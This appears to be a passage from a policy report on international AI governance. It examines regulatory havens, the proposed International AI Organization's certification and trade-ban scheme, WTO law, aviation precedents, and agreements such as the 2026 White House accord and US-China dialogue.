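|---|---|---|
| Main reason to relax rules | Fees from companies that do business elsewhere | Income, military strength and a champion of its own |
| Where the harm falls | Almost all abroad | Partly on its own residents |
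| What it needs from others | Dollars, customers, chips and models | Mainly customers |
| Example | Marshall Islands | United States or China |

A small haven readily relaxes its rules because it collects fees and suffers almost none of the harm. It is also likely to tighten them under outside pressure, since its companies need things it cannot supply. Such pressure is probably why offshore company providers became strict about checking identity.

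A major power has more to lose from lenient rules than a haven does, because its own residents use the agents and suffer some of the damage. But if it shields its companies anyway, other countries can do much less about it. The United States won an exception to the global minimum tax for its own multinationals, which no haven could have done. It also controls much of what officials would withhold from a haven, including dollars and advanced chips. China is more vulnerable to losing access to chips, but it has its own banks and payment system, and the best open-weight models.

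Access to their own customers is the main thing that other countries still control. The EU can refuse to let an American agent rank job applicants in Germany even if the US government objects to the AI Act, although most such rules are unlikely to spread to the United States through the Brussels effect. The EU would also have to accept any tariffs the United States imposed in response, whereas a threat against the Marshall Islands would not provoke tariffs.

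When a developer in California or Hangzhou keeps a dangerous model in-house, other countries depend mostly on the limits set by that developer's government. For American developers, those limits come largely from state laws, so people in Germany or Kenya have some interest in whether Illinois's audits survive.

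## Agreements that could hold when some states stay out

A German voter has no say over Illinois's audits, but Germany could negotiate common limits with other governments. Some states would probably refuse to join, so any agreement would have to work without them. The fullest design for such an agreement is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies or products. Certified countries would refuse to trade in AI with uncertified ones. The proposal leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues expect to take much longer to negotiate.

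### What a country would need for a certificate

The IAIO would write minimum standards with regulators and companies, and each country would put them into its own law. As an example, Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence. The first would be required for any model that takes more than about 10²⁴ operations to train, and the developer would have to describe the data and hardware in advance and have the model tested for risks. The second would be required for companies that use a lot of computing power for training, and would depend on their security and past conduct. The third would be required for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers.

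The thresholds for models and data centres fit together. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the figure used earlier for Colossus, 1,000 chips would reach the threshold for models in about a month:

*10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days*

But like the American limit on renting chips, the thresholds would miss small AI-run companies, which only run models that others have trained. Members would have to add standards for agents, such as requiring a named person to be responsible for each one. The design allows this, since a certificate can cover whatever rules the members agree on.

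IAIO auditors would check a country's laws and whether its regulator can enforce them. National regulators would inspect the companies, which would make it less likely that an international inspector learns a developer's secrets and passes them to a rival. A country without the expertise could ask the IAIO to inspect companies for it, but would still have to punish offenders itself. The auditors would need to examine closely what regulators do, because practice can differ from written law, as Findley and colleagues found with shell companies.

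Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting advanced chips and models to those countries, and share information so that a buyer refused in one country could not get the same chips in another. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in their summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major players could start, and that these players' trade rules would give other countries a reason to join.

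### Why members would enforce the bans

International agreements often fail because a country that punishes a rule-breaker bears the loss alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose ten countries agree to ban AI from an uncertified haven. In this example, with invented figures, each ban costs the country that imposes it $10 million in lost trade and gives each of the ten countries $3 million in extra safety. If all ten impose the ban, each gains $30 million in safety and loses $10 million in trade. But a country that quietly drops its own ban saves $10 million and loses only $3 million, so all ten are tempted to drop theirs.

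Trager and colleagues would make the ban a condition of certification. A country that dropped the ban would lose its certificate and therefore its access to the other nine markets. If that access is worth $50 million, cheating to gain $7 million would no longer be worthwhile. A government that wanted to avoid enforcing the ban would have to persuade the others to change the rules, so the difficulty of collective action would now protect the ban.

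This works only if each country expects the others to punish a member that cheats, and if the IAIO is willing to withdraw an important member's certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Those countries might not join without the seats, but the seats would also help them block penalties against themselves.

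Some evidence supports linking agreements to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to achieve their aims. However, governments may sign trade agreements mainly when they already intend to keep them.

### Would trade law allow the bans?

An uncertified country could challenge the trade bans at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO agreements let governments restrict trade to protect essential security, or to protect life and health if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. Trager and colleagues expect that the bans might have to pass a "necessity test". WTO judges would weigh how important the aim is, how much the bans contribute to it, how much they restrict trade and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think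 the bans would probably pass if they reduced the risks, partly because WTO rules favour measures based on international standards.

That seems a little optimistic, because certifying countries instead of companies would shut out a careful developer whose government had failed the audit. That government could argue that inspecting the developer directly would be a milder measure. The bans would also have to treat domestic companies equally. The United States lost its gambling dispute with Antigua partly because it had not shown that its restrictions applied equally to American companies that took remote bets on horse races.

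A major power might not wait for a ruling before imposing tariffs on members of the IAIO.

### Finding uncertified AI in a product

A customs officer can inspect a shipment but cannot tell which AI model wrote a report or designed a car seat. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Regulators would have to rely mostly on records, such as a seller's declaration of who trained its model and where it runs, backed by audits and penalties for false declarations.

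This could work for an agent that a company sells openly to German employers. It would be much harder for AI further back in the supply chain. If a carmaker has 20 suppliers, each of them has another 20, and so on, the first three tiers contain

*20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 companies*

Any of them might have used an uncertified agent. The timber trade has a similar problem, because certified and uncertified planks can look the same. The Forest Stewardship Council therefore certifies the companies that trade the wood. Doing the same for AI would involve a large part of the economy. A workable ban would probably have to be limited to products that customers buy mainly for the AI, and to sensitive uses such as hiring. That would leave open the route through intermediaries such as the consultancy in Singapore.

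Open-weight models would be harder still to keep out. Trager and colleagues would require any AI involved in developing a product to have been trained in a certified country. If China had no certificate, a German company that ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers to develop a product would break the rule, even though nothing had passed through customs. An inspector with access to the servers could compare the model's parameters with the published ones, but would first need a reason to visit.

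### How many markets are enough?

The relocation test from the start of the report gives a rough idea of how many markets have to join. In that example, an AI-run company makes $10 million a year before compliance costs, saves $2 million of those costs by moving to a haven, and pays $1 million a year in moving costs and expected penalties. The table shows what happens as more countries ban AI based in the haven.

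| Share of former market the company keeps | Profit lost, $ million | Net result of moving, $ million | Moving pays only if compliance costs more than, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| 40% | 6 | −5 | 7 |
| 10% | 9 | −8 | 10 |

The company still breaks even if it loses 10 per cent of its market, so the members together need to account for only slightly more than 10 per cent of that market. If complying cost $5 million, they would need to account for more than 40 per cent.

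The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the EU and China about a sixth each. If the company's sales followed output, the EU alone could deter the move when compliance costs $2 million. At $5 million, the EU would need the United States, or a coalition that included China, Japan, Britain and India. An agreement therefore needs fewer members when its rules cost less to follow. Real companies' sales are less evenly spread, and an agreement without the United States would do little to deter a company that sells almost entirely to Americans.

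Once the members' markets are large enough, companies that need customers there leave the haven whether or not it joins the agreement, so its government loses little by tightening its rules. If it kept its rules loose, it could still collect fees from companies that sell only to uncertified countries or make money from fraud.

### When the missing state makes the chips or the models

The United States may well stay out of such agreements. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

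If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would make their own companies less productive. They could also refuse to send Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips to American companies, but the American government could withhold Nvidia's chips and American cloud services in return. Limiting chip exports would badly hurt a small haven, but doing the same to the United States would start a trade war in which both sides lost something they could not quickly replace.

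Requiring members to enforce the bans could make a major state's exit more damaging. Suppose certified countries produce 80 per cent of world output, including 26 per cent from the United States. If the United States leaves, the others still have 54 per cent, more than the 40 per cent needed to make moving to a haven unprofitable in the example with compliance costs of $5 million. But each of them must now ban American AI or lose its own certificate. If countries with another 15 per cent of world output choose American AI, only 39 per cent remains, and moving to a haven becomes profitable again. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a key state could set off such a cascade, leaving members with a weaker agreement or none.

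If China stayed out, members could block its hosted services, but they would also have to stop their own companies from using its open-weight models.

Members could soften the bans by admitting companies that agree to inspection, even if their countries are uncertified. Trager and colleagues discuss a related option, in which the IAIO or a leading state inspects foreign companies directly as a condition of trade. They warn that it would be controversial and could make certification less attractive. A Californian developer could then keep its European customers, but the American government would have less reason to join. The exemption may still be worthwhile, since inspecting developers is safer than letting the agreement collapse.

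### Aviation and other models

Aviation offers the closest precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines and publishes the results, but the power to ground planes belongs to national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can bar a country's airlines if it decides the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have related policies.

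The penalty can be less than a complete ban. In 2021 the American regulator downgraded Mexico's safety rating because its aviation authority did not meet the standards. Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. A similar freeze on new AI contracts would harm members less than cutting off products their companies already use, so they might be more willing to impose it.

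Trager and colleagues point out that airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation also made flying safer, so the figures do not show how much the audits helped.

The table compares the proposal with aviation and three other arrangements that affect outsiders.

| Arrangement | Who is judged | What members withhold | Outsider's consent needed? | How a major power is treated |
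|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed IAIO | Countries | Customers, and possibly chips and models | No | Same rules on paper, perhaps with a reserved board seat |
| Aviation audits | Countries' aviation regulators | Landing rights or new routes | For the ICAO's audit, but not for the penalty | Same standards, but its own regulator can also judge others |
| Port state control | Ships, with flags ranked too | Entry to port and time at sea | No | Its ships face inspection, but it can send them elsewhere |
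| Financial blacklists | Countries | Easy access to foreign banks | No | The task force suspended Russia in 2023 without blacklisting it |
| Minimum tax | Large multinational groups | The benefit of a low tax rate | No | The United States won an exemption for its groups |

Members impose the penalties on their own territory or companies, so outsiders do not have to agree to them. Port inspectors can also admit a safe ship registered in a country with a poor safety record. The IAIO could not make a similar exception for a safe developer in a country that fails its standards unless members added inspections of individual developers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that aviation was easier to start regulating because the major powers' interests were largely aligned. On AI, each major power may hope that rules will slow its rivals more than itself.

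### What coordination costs

An agreement can be risky even for countries that want it. Inspectors may learn how to build the technology they are supposed to control, and some governments are believed to have gained such knowledge through the IAEA. Leaving inspections to national regulators reduces this risk, but the people who write the standards may still need to know developers' latest methods.

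International rules can also fall out of date. If training methods become ten times more efficient, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations will need only 10²³, and it will fall below the threshold at which its developer needs a licence. One government can lower the threshold quickly, but dozens of governments may argue about it for months. A small group of allies could act faster, but countries left out of the negotiations would be less likely to accept the result.

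Poorer countries would find it hardest to qualify, since they have fewer experts to run a regulator and little power to influence the standards. Weak administration could lose them access to both customers and chips even if they never wanted to be havens. The ICAO has tried to address this problem by helping countries that fall short. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training there. An IAIO would need money for similar work, because without it the members would mostly be punishing countries for being poor.

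### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government had adopted anything like the IAIO by early December 2026, and none of the main international initiatives on AI could shut a country out of a market.

The United Nations has set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and an annual dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. Neither can make binding rules. A separate series of summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi also produced voluntary commitments, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has an AI treaty that will legally bind the countries that ratify it once it takes effect, but it relies on reports and meetings to enforce it, not trade penalties.

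In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with the American government. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

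The six companies in the accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December, they and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The article quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

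The accord could still change what these companies do, because auditors may find problems that company staff missed or kept quiet about. A company that falsely claimed to have met its commitments might also face legal action for deceiving customers or investors. But a company can apparently leave without a penalty. The accord also does nothing about an AI-run company in the Marshall Islands, or about a foreign developer that never signed it.

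The United States and China have agreed mainly to talk. After a September summit in Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, called it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

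Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would be a meaningful limit if both armed forces kept to it, but outsiders would find it very hard to check whether they did. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the larger claim that they also agreed on minimum safety rules for AI, but there is little public evidence of what those rules are.

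A shared testing method could eventually help the two countries agree on a standard, and an incident channel might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither would let one country punish the other for breaking a promise. Each can still restrict trade on its own, and the United States introduced new limits on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect those limits to test the improvement in relations.
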